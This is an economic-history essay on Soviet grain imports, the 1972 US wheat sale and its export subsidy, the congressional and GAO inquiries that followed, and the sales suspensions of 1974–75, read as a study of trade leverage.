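# Grain sales and the 1980 grain embargo as economic leverage on the Soviet Union

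## Why the Soviet Union bought grain abroad, and how trade becomes pressure

Until about 1970 the Soviet Union usually exported more grain than it imported. During the 1970s it became one of the world's largest buyers, with much of its grain coming from the United States, its main Cold War rival. Successive American governments tried to use this trade for political influence. Richard Nixon's administration backed a very large sale in 1972, partly in the hope of better relations. Gerald Ford's administration suspended sales in 1975 until Moscow accepted a schedule of purchases. On 4 January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter stopped all sales above 8 million tons a year. This measure, usually called the grain embargo, was always partial, and Ronald Reagan lifted it on 24 April 1981.

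These episodes raise the question of when selling or withholding a good gives the seller power over the buyer. Governments now face the same question over advanced AI chips. Much depends on how badly the buyer needs the good and who else will supply it. The Soviet need for grain began with a decision about meat.

### Meat, feed and the weather

Soviet leaders set output targets for every crop and livestock product and fixed the price of meat in state shops. The Soviet diet was poor by Western standards. According to David's *Was the USSR Producing Enough Food?* (2024), a study of American intelligence work on Soviet farming, grain and potatoes still made up about two-thirds of the diet in 1970, against less than a third in the United States. Leonid Brezhnev, who became leader in 1964, wanted people to eat better, and especially to eat more meat. The exact date of the shift toward meat is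 a little uncertain. The CIA memorandum *The Soviet Grain Supply, 1971* (1971) traced it to a campaign against meat shortages that began in 1969, while *Agricultural Trade* (1989), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, placed the decision in 1970.

Meat was short because money incomes kept rising while shop prices stayed the same, so people could afford more meat than the farms produced. Output stalled in 1968 and fell by 3 percent in 1969. Queues lengthened, and shops in some cities had no meat. Higher prices would have shortened the queues, but when the government raised meat prices in 1962, during feed shortages, major protests broke out in at least one region. Brezhnev's government chose to increase meat production instead.

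More meat required more grain. Planners expanded pig herds and poultry flocks, which gain weight quickly when heavily fed but live mainly on grain. Soviet farms also used about twice as much feed as American farms for each pound of weight gained. A broiler chicken reached market weight in 8 weeks in the United States and 12 to 14 in the Soviet Union, and a pig took six months in the United States and about ten in the Soviet Union. CIA analysts blamed low-protein feed, weak breeding stock and poor management. They estimated that the use of grain as feed rose by roughly 50 percent between the 1968 and 1970 crop years. A year later, the CIA's *Some Aspects of Recent Soviet Grain Purchases* (1972) gave a lower figure of about 40 percent between 1968 and 1971. The amount of grain that people ate had not changed in ten years, so the growth was all in feed.

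Even record harvests did not cover the increase. In 1970 Soviet farms fed 15 million tons of wheat to animals, three times the normal rate, and the government released wheat from its reserves to make this possible. That left little in reserve for bad harvests, which were frequent. Most Soviet farmland lay far north, with a short growing season and little rain. CIA analysts judged in *The Soviet Grain Situation in Fiscal Year 1974* that weather affected Soviet output perhaps more than that of any other major producer. They gave the coming crop only two chances in three of falling between 133 and 172 million tons.

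The CIA figures below, in millions of tons, show how the trade balance changed. The trade figures cover roughly the twelve months from July of the harvest year, which the grain trade calls the "marketing year", and the last line is a forecast from August 1972.

| Harvest | Usable crop | Exports | Imports | Net exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 92 | 5.3 | 10.4 | −5.0 |
| 1965 | 100 | 4.4 | 9.5 | −5.2 |
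| 1968 | 135 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 1969 | 128 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 1970 | 150 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1971 | 148 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 1972 | 132 | 8.0 | 24.2 | −16.2 |

The 1972 crop was larger than the 1969 crop, yet the Soviet Union went from net exports of about 5 million tons in 1969 to expected net imports of about 16 million in 1972. Bad weather alone cannot explain the change. Between those years the herds had grown and the reserves had shrunk, and in 1972 the fodder crops also did badly. Soviet buyers had already ordered 3.5 million tons of Canadian wheat by February 1972, and the CIA's analysts thought Moscow had decided on large regular imports before the weather turned. Soviet exports stayed steady because most of this grain went to Eastern Europe, Cuba and other client states, which Moscow supplied as a matter of policy.

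When the Soviet Union's 1975 crop came in 56 million tons below the previous one, US Department of Agriculture economists estimated that the country fed 18 million tons less to animals, took 14 million tons out of stocks and raised its net imports by 25 million (Zeimetz 1991, *USSR Agricultural Trade*). Zeimetz also collected several estimates of how imports responded to harvests over longer periods. They disagree a good deal, but in most of them a fall of one million tons in Soviet output led to between 120,000 and 400,000 tons of extra imports, and the rest of the loss fell on animals and reserves. This limits the use of grain as pressure, because a country that can absorb most of a shortfall at home can also absorb part of a refusal to sell. However, the Soviet government became less willing to absorb shortfalls this way, and after 1975–76 it never again cut its herds seriously because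 of a poor harvest.

The Soviet Union could also afford to buy grain. Western exporters wanted dollars or other convertible money, which it earned mainly from oil, gas, gold and arms. At 1970 prices it had to sell more than 40 barrels of oil to pay for one ton of grain. By 1975 it needed 13 barrels, and by 1980 only 5.

### Who sold the grain

Only a few sellers could supply such quantities: the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, where France was the main exporter. The United States was a minor supplier at first. Between 1960 and 1971 the Soviet Union imported 36 million tons of grain, most of it wheat. Canada sold almost 60 percent of this and the United States 5 percent, all of it in a single deal in 1964.

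The meat programme shifted Soviet needs toward coarse grains, also called feed grains, such as corn, barley and sorghum, which make up most of what animals eat. Soviet imports of these grains rose from under half a million tons a year in 1966–71 to over 8 million in 1972–73, and American farms grew 60 percent of that. By the early 1980s, according to GAO, the United States had more than half of the world's corn exports. It therefore had more leverage with corn than with wheat, though this advantage was limited because farmers can also feed pigs wheat or barley, as Soviet farms did on a large scale in 1970.

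Private trading companies, including Cargill, Continental Grain, Bunge and Louis Dreyfus, sold American grain abroad rather than the government, and a handful of them handled most of the business. Farmers' cooperatives had only 7 to 8 percent of direct exports, according to the Farmer Cooperative Service (1976), a branch of the Department of Agriculture. The big companies also traded grain from Argentina, Australia and Europe, so a firm barred from shipping from New Orleans could still look for a cargo in Buenos Aires. Canada and Australia sold their wheat through national boards.

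The Soviet Union bought its grain through a single state trading organisation, Exportkhleb. It knew the whole Soviet order, while each American company knew only its own share, and in the early 1970s Washington had no system for adding up what the companies had sold. Exportkhleb could therefore buy a great deal of grain before anyone noticed.

Washington had its own reasons to want the sales. Under its farm programmes, the government lent farmers money against their crop at a set price per bushel, the loan rate. If the market price stayed below that rate, a farmer could keep the money and hand over the grain, so the loan rate worked as a price floor and left the government with stocks to store. A large foreign customer would reduce that surplus and please the farm states. This eagerness to sell weakened the American bargaining position from the start, because it made it hard to threaten to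 withhold grain.

### What officials hoped grain would buy

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, called their use of trade "linkage." They made progress or trade in one area depend on Soviet conduct in another, so that Moscow could not expect benefits such as credits and machinery while it stirred up a crisis elsewhere. In practice, this often meant holding trade back. Peter Peterson, Nixon's adviser on international economic policy, assured the White House in a 1971 memorandum, which the State Department has published, that he was restraining "premature Administration enthusiasm" about trade with the East until other negotiations had progressed.

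Evans's *Agriculture Sales and the Making of Détente*, which draws on White House and agency files, shows that some officials expected grain sales to dispose of surpluses and win farmers over to détente, the policy of relaxing tensions with Moscow. They also expected the Soviet Union to come to depend on American farms, which would give Washington something to bargain with. Peterson imagined that Moscow might owe the United States billions of dollars within ten years. When North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union armed, attacked the South in the spring of 1972, Kissinger and his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt considered delaying the grain talks to get Moscow to press its ally to stop. Yet a few months earlier, the government's own working group on Soviet trade had concluded that the Americans were more eager to sell grain than the Russians were to buy it.

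In *The New Economic Togetherness* (1973), a study for the RAND research institute, Nathan Leites noted that the prevailing American view had changed within a few years from seeing trade with Moscow as harmful to seeing it as beneficial. With some irony, he set statements of American hopes beside Soviet calculations.

Kissinger was more cautious than many of the enthusiasts. In a 1974 statement on détente, he described economic relations "as an act of policy, not primarily of commercial opportunity" (Ford Library, 1974). Trade was to give Moscow a stake in good relations that it would lose by returning to confrontation. But he argued from the early Cold War that refusing to trade would not change the Soviet system or moderate its foreign policy, and that other industrial countries had sold to the East anyway. On this reasoning, which Carter's embargo would later test, a seller has influence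 only while it is selling, and it loses some of that influence each time it uses the threat of stopping.

### Four aims, and the problem of the other seller

The sender of a trade restriction is the state that imposes it, and the target is the state it is aimed at. Senders restrict trade for different reasons, and much of the later disagreement about the 1980 embargo arose because people had different reasons in mind.

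Coercion is an attempt to change what the target does. A sender might refuse to sell grain until Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Punishment harms the target whether or not it changes course. Moscow might keep its army in Afghanistan but have to spend more for each ton of corn. Denial keeps the good out of the target's hands, which in this case means less feed and eventually less meat. In 1980, the CIA's *USSR: Impact of Restricted US Grain Exports* projected that the American restriction would leave the Soviet Union at least 10 million tons short and cut its meat output by 2 to 3 percent. Signalling shows resolve to the target or to onlookers. A president who gives up grain sales in an election year can show allies and Moscow that he takes an invasion seriously, even if Soviet livestock still get enough feed. GAO auditors acknowledged that the embargo "may have had some symbolic value",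 though they thought its success was limited.

These aims are hard to achieve with grain because it is fungible, or interchangeable. A ton of Argentine corn feeds chickens as well as a ton from Iowa. If the United States refuses to sell, the target can look for replacement supply from countries that did not join the restriction. Replacement supply hurts some of the four aims more than others. It undoes denial ton for ton. It softens punishment less reliably, because the target may still have to pay more, wait longer or take wheat where it wanted corn. It also weakens coercion, which was already the most demanding aim because the pain has to outweigh whatever the target gains from the conduct in question. A signal can survive full replacement, and the sender's own losses may even make it more believable.

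## The 1972 grain purchases and the subsidy that lowered their price

Nixon's officials began looking in 1969 for goods they could sell to Moscow as a first step toward better relations. Grain was the easiest choice because it avoided the military objections to selling machinery and technology and, unlike lower tariffs on Soviet goods, did not need a vote in Congress. When the White House proposed grain talks in early 1972, every executive department approved, according to Evans, although they had disagreed for three years about Soviet trade in general. Few of them expected to earn much from it. Kissinger had told Nixon in February 1971 that his advisers agreed the immediate economic gains from trade with communist countries would be small, even under the most generous rules.

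Soviet officials initially showed modest interest in American grain. Vladimir Matskevich, the agriculture minister, toured American farms in December 1971 and talked about long-term purchases of corn and soybeans. A month later a deputy trade minister proposed a five-year agreement for two or three million tons of grain a year. By the end of August 1972 the Soviet Union had bought about 12 million tons of American wheat alone.

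### From the Moscow talks to the credit agreement

Earl Butz, the secretary of agriculture, opened talks in Moscow on 10 April 1972. He offered credit from the Commodity Credit Corporation, the Agriculture Department's lending agency, on its usual terms of up to three years at 6⅛ percent interest. The Soviet side asked for five to ten years at 2 percent, which Butz later told Congress he could not legally offer. Kissinger, who hoped that Moscow would restrain North Vietnam, had told Butz not to conclude a deal yet, but the two sides were too far apart on credit to reach one anyway. The talks had stopped by 8 May.

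In mid-May Soviet officials signalled that they could accept the American interest rate after all, but only for a commitment of one or two years. Evans attributes this to the weather, which had killed about a third of the Soviet winter grain. But when Secretary of State William Rogers raised the poor harvest in Moscow on 24 May, the Soviet trade minister, Nikolai Patolichev, replied that the reports were wrong and the damaged fields were in good shape.

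The two governments signed the agreement in Washington on 8 July, after eleven days of talks. The United States offered up to $750 million in credit over three years, with no more than $500 million outstanding at any time. In return the Soviet Union promised to buy at least $750 million of American grain over the three years, including at least $200 million in the first. It could choose among wheat, corn, barley, sorghum, rye and oats. The agreement set no maximum and no price, and Exportkhleb could also buy as much as it liked for cash.

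The White House wanted the sale enough to consider waiving a shipping rule. Since 1963 the government had refused to finance cargoes on ships that called at Cuba. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 179*, Nixon told his negotiators to defend this rule but allowed them a one-time exception for the grain if Soviet objections blocked a shipping agreement. The October settlement kept the rule and reserved a third of the credit-financed grain for American ships, at higher freight rates.

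### Six companies and one buyer

A Soviet delegation arrived in late June. According to the opening statement in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Sale of Wheat to Russia* (1972), the record of hearings held that September, one group negotiated credit with the government while the other dealt privately with the grain companies. The first wheat contract with a company whose records GAO later examined dates from 5 July, three days before the credit agreement. The buyers then went home, but they returned unexpectedly in late July, this time asking only for wheat, and bought on a large scale until early August.

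GAO's *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia* lists the wheat contracts. I added the metric ton figures, converting at 60 pounds to the bushel.

| Company | Million bushels | Million tons |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Grain | 196.6 | 5.35 |
| Louis Dreyfus | 82.7 | 2.25 |
| Cargill | 73.5 | 2.00 |
| Cook Industries | 33.1 | 0.90 |
| Bunge | 22.0 | 0.60 |
| Garnac | 20.2 | 0.55 |
| Total | 428.1 | 11.65 |

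Other accounts give slightly different totals. *The Russian Wheat Deal* (Luttrell, 1973), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the Congressional Research Service (1973) both use 440 million bushels, or 12 million tons. Evans gives 400 million bushels and 12 million tons, but 400 million bushels of wheat weigh only 10.9 million tons. The contracts let the buyer raise or lower the quantity by 5 percent, which is more than the gap between 428 and 440 million bushels. Two companies also told GAO that they later delivered less wheat and substituted other grains, such as rye.

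The corn and soybean figures are less certain. On 19 July the CIA passed on unconfirmed reports that the Soviet Union had bought 5 million tons of American corn, roughly the amount of American coarse grain that reached Soviet ports in 1972–73. The soybean figure has to be inferred from two CIA totals for Soviet purchases from all countries. The agency counted 21.6 million tons of grain and soybeans on 11 August and 20.6 million tons of grain alone a week later, which suggests about a million tons of soybeans. Evans puts wheat at 60 percent of the American sale, which would imply nearly 8 million tons of everything else. A range of 6 to 8 million tons for purchases other than wheat is therefore reasonable. Butz expected the Soviet Union to spend between $900 million and $1 billion on American farm goods that fiscal year, about $700 million of it on wheat.

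### How the wheat subsidy worked

An export subsidy is a government payment to exporters that covers the gap between the domestic price and a lower price charged abroad. The United States had paid one on wheat since 1949 because its farm programmes held the domestic price above the world price. By 1972 it had spent about $4.3 billion subsidising exports of 10.5 billion bushels, an average of 41 cents a bushel.

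The Agriculture Department aimed to keep the export price of wheat at a Gulf of Mexico port near a target of $1.63 a bushel. Every market day it estimated what wheat cost on board ship there and announced a subsidy that covered most or all of the difference between that cost and the target. An exporter telephoned the department and offered to ship a quantity of wheat. If the department accepted, the exporter locked in that day's rate and collected the money after proving shipment. It did not have to show what it had paid for the wheat or which sale the subsidy was for. Since 1967 exporters had also been free to choose the day they registered for the subsidy.

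These are GAO's figures for hard red winter wheat, the kind that made up most of the Soviet purchase:

| Date, 1972 | Domestic price at port | Subsidy | Net export price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | $1.68¼ | 5¢ | $1.63¼ |
| 31 July | $1.79¾ | 16¢ | $1.63¾ |
| 7 August | $2.05 | 31¢ | $1.74 |
| 24 August | $2.12 | 38¢ | $1.74 |
| 25 August, older contracts | $2.09¾ | 47¢ | $1.62¾ |
| 25 August, new contracts | $2.09¾ | 38¢ | $1.71¾ |
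| 21 September | $2.39¾ | 14¢ | $2.25¾ |

Suppose a company had agreed to sell the Soviet Union wheat at $1.61 a bushel, close to the average price in the contracts GAO examined. If it bought the wheat and registered for the subsidy on 3 July, it paid $1.68¼ a bushel, received 5 cents and lost about 2 cents. If it waited until 24 August, it paid $2.12, received 38 cents and lost 13 cents. The loss was larger because the department had let the target rise earlier that month.

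On 25 August the department told exporters to stop relying on the old target, but gave them until 1 September to register earlier contracts at a special subsidy rate of 47 cents a bushel. The company in our example could now buy at $2.09¾ and again lose about 2 cents. The Soviet buyer paid $1.61 in every case, while the Treasury's share rose from 5 cents to 47. Twenty companies registered 280 million bushels at the special rate. That rate was at least 9 cents above the ordinary one throughout the week, so the concession cost at least $25 million.

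The companies had sold below the target because they expected to make up the difference by timing their registrations, moving wheat to port more cheaply than the department assumed, and earning money in their grain elevators. A company that already held wheat could make a good profit by registering late. Wheat bought on 31 July and registered at a subsidy of 47 cents cost a net $1.32¾ before storage. But few companies had much wheat in hand, and the five that opened their books to GAO reported between a profit of 2 cents a bushel and a loss of 1.9 cents on the Soviet sales. Their sales to other customers offered better margins, since they could charge more and still collect the subsidy.

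The Agriculture Department had budgeted $67 million for wheat export subsidies that fiscal year and spent about $316 million. GAO traced about $156 million of that to wheat for other countries, which leaves about $160 million for the Soviet wheat, or roughly 37 cents a bushel. Many accounts mistakenly attribute the whole $316 million to the Soviet sale.

### Who knew what

A buyer of 12 million tons would normally drive up the price as it bought and pay much more for its last cargo than its first. Exportkhleb avoided this partly by negotiating separately and secretly with each company, which kept the size of its order from the market. The domestic price rose by only about 12 cents in July, then jumped in the first week of August. The subsidy shielded Exportkhleb from the increase. The department had assured the companies that it would keep the target price near $1.63, so they had little reason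 to ask for more.

Butz told the House committee that exporters did not tell each other or his department what they had sold, and that the Russians were not talking either. As evidence, he noted that on 6 July nine exporters had offered the government 7 million bushels of wheat at about $1.70 a bushel, which would have been foolish if they had expected the price to rise by more than 40 cents within two months. GAO's findings support him. On the eve of the first sale, the five companies it examined had together sold 6.5 million bushels more than they had bought, whereas companies with inside information would have been buying heavily.

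The evidence is incomplete because Louis Dreyfus refused to open its records and GAO could not rule out deals through affiliates. Continental must also have suspected something, since it alone sold the Soviet Union over 5 million tons, about twice the annual purchases Soviet officials had proposed in January. But the sellers wanted secrecy almost as much as the buyer did, because a company that has sold wheat it does not yet own wants the price to stay low until it has bought enough to cover the sale.

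The Agriculture Department's own Commodity Exchange Authority, which regulated the futures markets, collected reports on large traders' positions. The officials who ran the subsidy did not receive these reports, and the assistant secretary in charge began to get them only around July 1973. The reports were weekly and did not separate exports from domestic business, so they would not have shown the Soviet order directly. GAO still thought they would have alerted the department sooner to unusually large sales.

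Farmers knew the least, and growers in the Southwest, where the harvest comes early and few farms have storage, had often sold before the price rose. The department estimated that by 15 July farmers had sold 330 million bushels, about a sixth of the combined total of the new crop and the old wheat they still held.

### Was the sale a mistake at the time?

In defending the sale, Luttrell accepted that it raised food prices, which climbed steeply in 1973, but argued that nobody could have known in the summer of 1972 how far they would climb. On 15 August, when much of the buying was public, traders in Chicago were pricing wheat for delivery in May 1973 at $1.85 a bushel. The actual price that May was $2.71. Traders were further off on soybeans. In mid-September they expected a price of $3.53 for the following May, and it reached $8.27. Failed harvests elsewhere, a collapse in Peru's output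 of fish meal for animal feed, and a weaker dollar added to demand for American crops after the Soviet contracts were signed.

The United States also had plenty of wheat. It began the season with 865 million bushels in stock and expected to harvest 1,551 million more. Americans and foreign customers had used about 1,516 million a year over the previous two years. If the whole Soviet purchase came on top of that, about 460 million bushels would have been left. Since the early 1950s officials had treated such stocks as a burden to store and get rid of, and the government was paying farmers to leave about 50 million acres unplanted each year. The Agriculture Department calculated that the Soviet sale saved the Treasury a net $457 million by cutting storage costs and payments to farmers. Luttrell blamed the price-support system that had created the surplus, rather than the officials who sold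 it.

His evidence from the futures market is weaker than it looks, because futures prices reflect what traders know, and the traders did not know how much Exportkhleb had bought. Their surprise does not show what the government could have found out.

CIA analysts had been warning about Soviet grain needs for months. In late March 1972 they thought it almost certain that Moscow would buy more than the 3.5 million tons it had already ordered. In April they briefed Butz in person and wrote that a large share of any further imports would have to come from the United States. Andrew Marshall of the National Security Council staff reviewed their reports for Kissinger a year later, because Kissinger believed poor intelligence had let the Soviet Union take advantage of the United States. Marshall (1973), in *Soviet Grain, an Intelligence Failure?*, concluded that the main failure was in communication.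 The written reports were too muted. The key analyst took his worries directly to people he knew at the Agriculture Department, but the department was used to surpluses and preferred its own sources. Butz and his assistant secretary, Clarence Palmby, had turned down the CIA's regular intelligence bulletin.

Marshall's own list of reports suggests a milder verdict. The warnings before July were of larger imports, but nothing close to the 27 million tons that the Soviet Union had ordered from all its suppliers by mid-September. In May the CIA thought that purchases under the American credit might reach $500 million a year. On 6 July it was still reporting estimates of a Soviet crop above 170 million tons, close to a normal year. The clear warning came on 10 August, when a memorandum to Kissinger, Butz and Peter Peterson, by then the secretary of commerce, put Soviet purchases at 21.6 million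 tons.

By then it was too late to charge Moscow more, because the Soviet contracts were at fixed prices and the last big round of buying had just ended. If the department had cut the subsidy on 11 August, the loss would have fallen on the exporting companies. Its real chance came in July. According to the Congressional Research Service, letters released by Congressman John Melcher show that the Canadian and Australian wheat boards, which were also selling to Moscow, advised the department that month to reduce the subsidy and let world prices rise. The research service also noted that the other exporting countries could not supply large amounts that summer, so the United States was close to being a monopolist facing a buyer who needed the grain. The United States sold at a discount even though this was probably the best bargaining position it would have with the Soviet Union for years.

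I think Luttrell is right about the decision to sell but only partly right about the price. A government with 865 million bushels in store had good reason to welcome a large customer, and it could not have foreseen the prices of 1973. But it could have questioned its fixed price target in July without a forecast, because the domestic price was already rising and two rival sellers were telling it to charge more. It failed to do so out of habit, after two decades in which the problem had always been too much wheat.

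### The political return

The White House expected more than money for the grain. Before Nixon's summit with Brezhnev in May 1972, National Security Council staff advised him to hold back the economic agreements, including the grain deal, until near the end of the visit so that he could use them "implicitly as a carrot" in the political talks. The grain deal was not ready in time because Patolichev would not commit himself on credit, and the two sides signed it six weeks after Nixon went home.

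It is hard to identify any political concession that Moscow made in return. Kissinger tried to link the grain to Vietnam in April, when Moscow was still refusing the credit terms and had little to lose from a delay. By July Moscow badly needed the grain, but the agreement Washington signed contained no political conditions. The Soviets made commercial concessions, accepting the standard interest rate and, in October, higher freight rates for American ships.

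The low price did not win Soviet goodwill either. Butz insisted that the Russians had bought on the same terms as any other customer, which was largely true, because the target price had been in place long before they arrived. Moscow had no reason to feel grateful for a discount that a Japanese or European buyer could also get. The Agriculture Department set the price to manage the American surplus, and officials who wanted to use trade for foreign policy had little control over that price. They could not easily have lowered it as a favour or raised it as a penalty without changing the programme for every buyer.

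Historians have mostly judged that the longer-term hope of making the Soviet Union depend on American grain failed. John Lewis Gaddis described détente as an attempt to persuade Soviet leaders that being contained was in their own interest. Evans treats the grain sale as a weak example of that strategy, because the trade it started survived the later collapse of relations but did nothing to prevent it. Raymond Garthoff, who saw détente as a structure built too quickly, nonetheless counted the deal among its most important early economic steps. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets had given the United States "a lesson in the handicaps a market economy has" in dealing with a state buyer.

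There were reasons for doubt in 1972 as well. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Moscow had treated the United States as a seller of last resort. In 1963 the Soviets bought American wheat only after buying heavily from Canada and Australia, and they returned to their usual suppliers once their harvests recovered.

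## From the 1972 scandal to the 1975 grain agreement

The grain companies had signed most of the Soviet contracts before the public learned how large they were. The sale then became an issue in the 1972 presidential election. Nixon's Democratic opponent, George McGovern, charged that it had been good only for the grain traders, and newspaper columnists called it the great grain robbery. Public anger continued after the election and changed what American officials wanted from the grain trade. In 1972 they had hoped that selling grain would give them influence in Moscow. Gerald Ford, who became president in August 1974, twice stopped sales to the Soviet Union to hold down food prices at home.

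### Taxpayers, farmers and shoppers

Taxpayers objected because the Treasury had spent more than $300 million on wheat export subsidies in a single year, and about half of that had lowered the price of wheat for the Soviet Union, a Cold War rival.

Many wheat growers in the Southwest had sold their crop before the price rose, and the rise then reduced their government payment. Under the wheat programme, farmers received a payment on the part of the crop meant for American use. The Agriculture Department calculated it from the average price of wheat between July and November, so a higher average meant a smaller payment, even for growers who had sold early at the old price. Graham Purcell, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Agriculture hearings in September 1972, put the average by then at $2.27 a bushel.

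Shoppers felt the effects later. Butz told the same hearings that the sale had added only about half a cent to the cost of the wheat in a loaf of bread. That was plausible, because a loaf contains little wheat, but bread was a small part of the problem. Expensive wheat pushes up the price of corn and other feed, which eventually makes meat more expensive. According to Luttrell, farm prices for wheat almost tripled in the year to August 1973, from $1.51 to $4.45 a bushel. Corn and soybeans more than doubled, steers rose by 55 percent and broiler chickens by 153 percent. Wholesale food prices rose by 29 percent.

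### The Soviet share of food inflation

The Soviet purchases were one of several causes. Besides the failed harvests abroad, the loss of Peruvian fish meal and the weaker dollar, Luttrell pointed to events on American farms. Cattle farmers were keeping young cows to enlarge their herds, which temporarily reduced the supply of beef. Many pig farmers had given up after heavy losses in 1971. The autumn harvest of 1972 went badly, and the money supply was growing fast.

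Two rough estimates suggest that the Soviet purchases accounted for about 2 percentage points of the roughly 14 percent rise in retail food prices in 1973. Critics of the deal put its cost to consumers at nearly $3 billion, about 2 percent of what Americans spent on food that year. *Economic and Energy Meeting* (Seidman 1975), a set of papers that Ford's economic adviser, William Seidman, prepared for the president, gives the Agriculture Department's forecasts for a later Soviet purchase. They implied that selling the Soviet Union 10 million tons would add about 1.5 percentage points to a year's rise in food prices, and that selling 16 million would add about 3. On this scale, the 12.9 million tons of American grain that the Soviet Union took in 1972–73 would have added a little over 2 points.

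Both methods are imprecise, but they suggest that the Soviet purchases caused roughly a sixth of the 1973 rise in food prices. The 1975 forecasts assumed much smaller American reserves than the country had in 1972, so they may overstate the effect of the earlier sale. But the sale also used up much of those reserves, so each later shock moved prices further than it otherwise would have. The purchases did raise food prices, but people who blamed Moscow for the whole increase were wrong.

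### What the investigators established

Purcell held hearings on 14, 18 and 19 September 1972. He raised the suspicion that the Agriculture Department had kept what it knew about Soviet needs from farmers, and that it was too close to the grain companies, which had hired senior officials from the department and sent their own executives to work in government.

The most awkward case was Clarence Palmby, the assistant secretary who had gone to Moscow with Butz for the credit talks in April 1972. He left the government in June, and by September he was testifying as a vice president of Continental Grain, which had sold nearly half of the Soviet wheat. Clifford Pulvermacher, who had run the department's export office, now managed the Washington office of Bunge, another seller. Palmby's successor, Carroll Brunthaver, had come from Cook, a third seller. Butz dismissed the criticism as election politics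 and warned that people with experience in the trade would refuse to serve if they had to face "character assassination."

These job moves were documented, but investigators did not establish that anyone had used them to pass on Soviet plans. The trading records that Continental and four other companies showed GAO suggested that no one had, though such records cannot rule out a private conversation.

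GAO's main report, published in July 1973, criticised the department more than the companies. It concluded that officials had kept the export price too low for several weeks and so paid more in subsidy than many of the sales required. It also found that the department's trading rules were inadequate for dealing with a state buyer that knew the full size of its order, and that farmers had not received timely information to help them decide when to sell. Officials had never thoroughly checked whether the subsidy programme worked.

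The auditors did find signs of large profits on sales to other countries. GAO gave 55 examples with possible profits of 2 to 53 cents a bushel, when traders regarded about 1.6 cents as normal. These examples covered only 6.9 million of the roughly 1.2 billion bushels the United States exported that year, and GAO did not choose them to be representative. They show that a company could profit greatly from the subsidy, but not how much the companies made in total.

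The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Henry Jackson, held its own inquiry and published *Russian grain transactions* in July 1974. The subcommittee blamed the Soviet purchases for U.S. grain shortages. It recommended that the Agriculture Department review the whole subsidy system before bringing any of it back, and that GAO report to Congress every year on any future farm export subsidies.

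The department's own audits recovered little. In a 1976 follow-up report, GAO listed $2.7 million in subsidy offers that officials had improperly made and about $6 million that the department was trying to reclaim from nine exporters. GAO had also asked about companies' sales to their own foreign branches, which a company could use to collect the subsidy before it had found a real customer, then sell the wheat later for more. The department examined a few of these contracts and questioned two. GAO wanted a larger sample, but officials refused to reopen the audit because they doubted they could prove abuse under the vague old rules.

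### Ending the subsidy and counting the sales

The Department of Agriculture stopped paying the wheat export subsidy on 22 September 1972, three days after the House hearings ended. The hearings had added pressure to end the subsidy, which was also no longer needed because foreign buyers were willing to pay American prices. None of the grain that the Soviet Union bought in 1974 and 1975 was subsidised.

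The department kept the legal power to pay the subsidy again. Officials told GAO that they saw no need to study a programme they did not expect to use, and by 1976 nobody had formally assessed its 23 years of results. GAO warned that surpluses could return and that a hurried new subsidy might repeat the old mistakes. The department started another export subsidy programme in 1985.

The second reform dealt with secrecy. From the autumn of 1973, exporters of wheat, feed grains, soybeans, cotton and related goods had to report their foreign sales to the department every week. By 1975 they also had 24 hours to report any sale of more than 50,000 tons. In June 1973 Washington and Moscow had signed an agreement to exchange farm information, which was meant to give the Americans earlier notice of Soviet needs.

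The reports showed what companies had sold, but not what foreign buyers were planning. In *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978), GAO judged that the system had not worked as an early warning and that its data were often late or inaccurate. In 1975 the Soviet Union again bought large amounts without announcing its plans, but the government was better informed than it had been in 1972. *Soviet Union Grain Announcement* (Carlson, 1975) shows that by 25 August 1975 White House staff had a table of Soviet purchases from every major exporter, including 10.3 million tons from the United States. Officials could now see a large purchase as it happened and decide whether to stop it.

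### The suspensions of 1974 and 1975

In the summer of 1973, when soybeans reached more than $12 a bushel, Nixon's administration tried to hold down prices by banning all exports of soybeans, cottonseed and the products made from them. The ban applied to every country, including friendly customers such as Japan, which depended heavily on American soybeans. Officials soon replaced it with a licensing system, and the restrictions ended that autumn.

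In 1974 drought damaged the American corn crop. The country's total grain supply fell to 226 million tons, the lowest in 15 years, and livestock farmers were losing money on expensive feed. In early October, Continental and Cook reported that they had sold the Soviet Union 3.2 million tons of corn and wheat. Ford, who had been president for two months and had made inflation his main economic concern, called in the heads of the companies and had them stop the sales. The two governments then agreed on a smaller amount. The figures that Seidman later gave Ford, in millions of tons, show Soviet purchases from the United States:

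| Season | Total | Wheat | Feed grains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | 2.8 | none | 2.8 |
| 1972–73 | 12.9 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| 1973–74 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 1974–75 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1975–76, to September | 9.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Farmers objected that the government left them to the market when prices were low and intervened when prices were high. In *The Russian Grain Sale* (1974), Bob Dole, a Republican senator from Kansas, told Jackson's subcommittee that more than a hundred Kansas farmers had called him and were "extremely angry." He reminded it that the government had also frozen beef prices the year before.

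Soviet buyers returned in July 1975, and the administration halted new sales once they had bought 9.8 million tons. Butz later explained that the government had only one crop report at that point, based on the area planted, and that the previous year's corn had deteriorated in July and August. He also mentioned Americans' "knee jerk emotional reaction" to selling anything to the Soviets. The timing angered farmers because the department had urged them to plant as much as they could that spring.

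The dockworkers wanted a tougher policy, and in August their union refused to load grain for the Soviet Union. On 26 August its president, Thomas Gleason, went to see Ford with George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO union federation, and leaders of the seamen's unions. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) for that day, Meany said that the country "got ripped off in 1972 and the American consumer had to pay for it." The others talked mostly about jobs at sea and complained that a Soviet shipping line was undercutting Pacific freight rates by 20 percent. Food prices made the boycott popular, but the unions also wanted more of the cargo for American ships.

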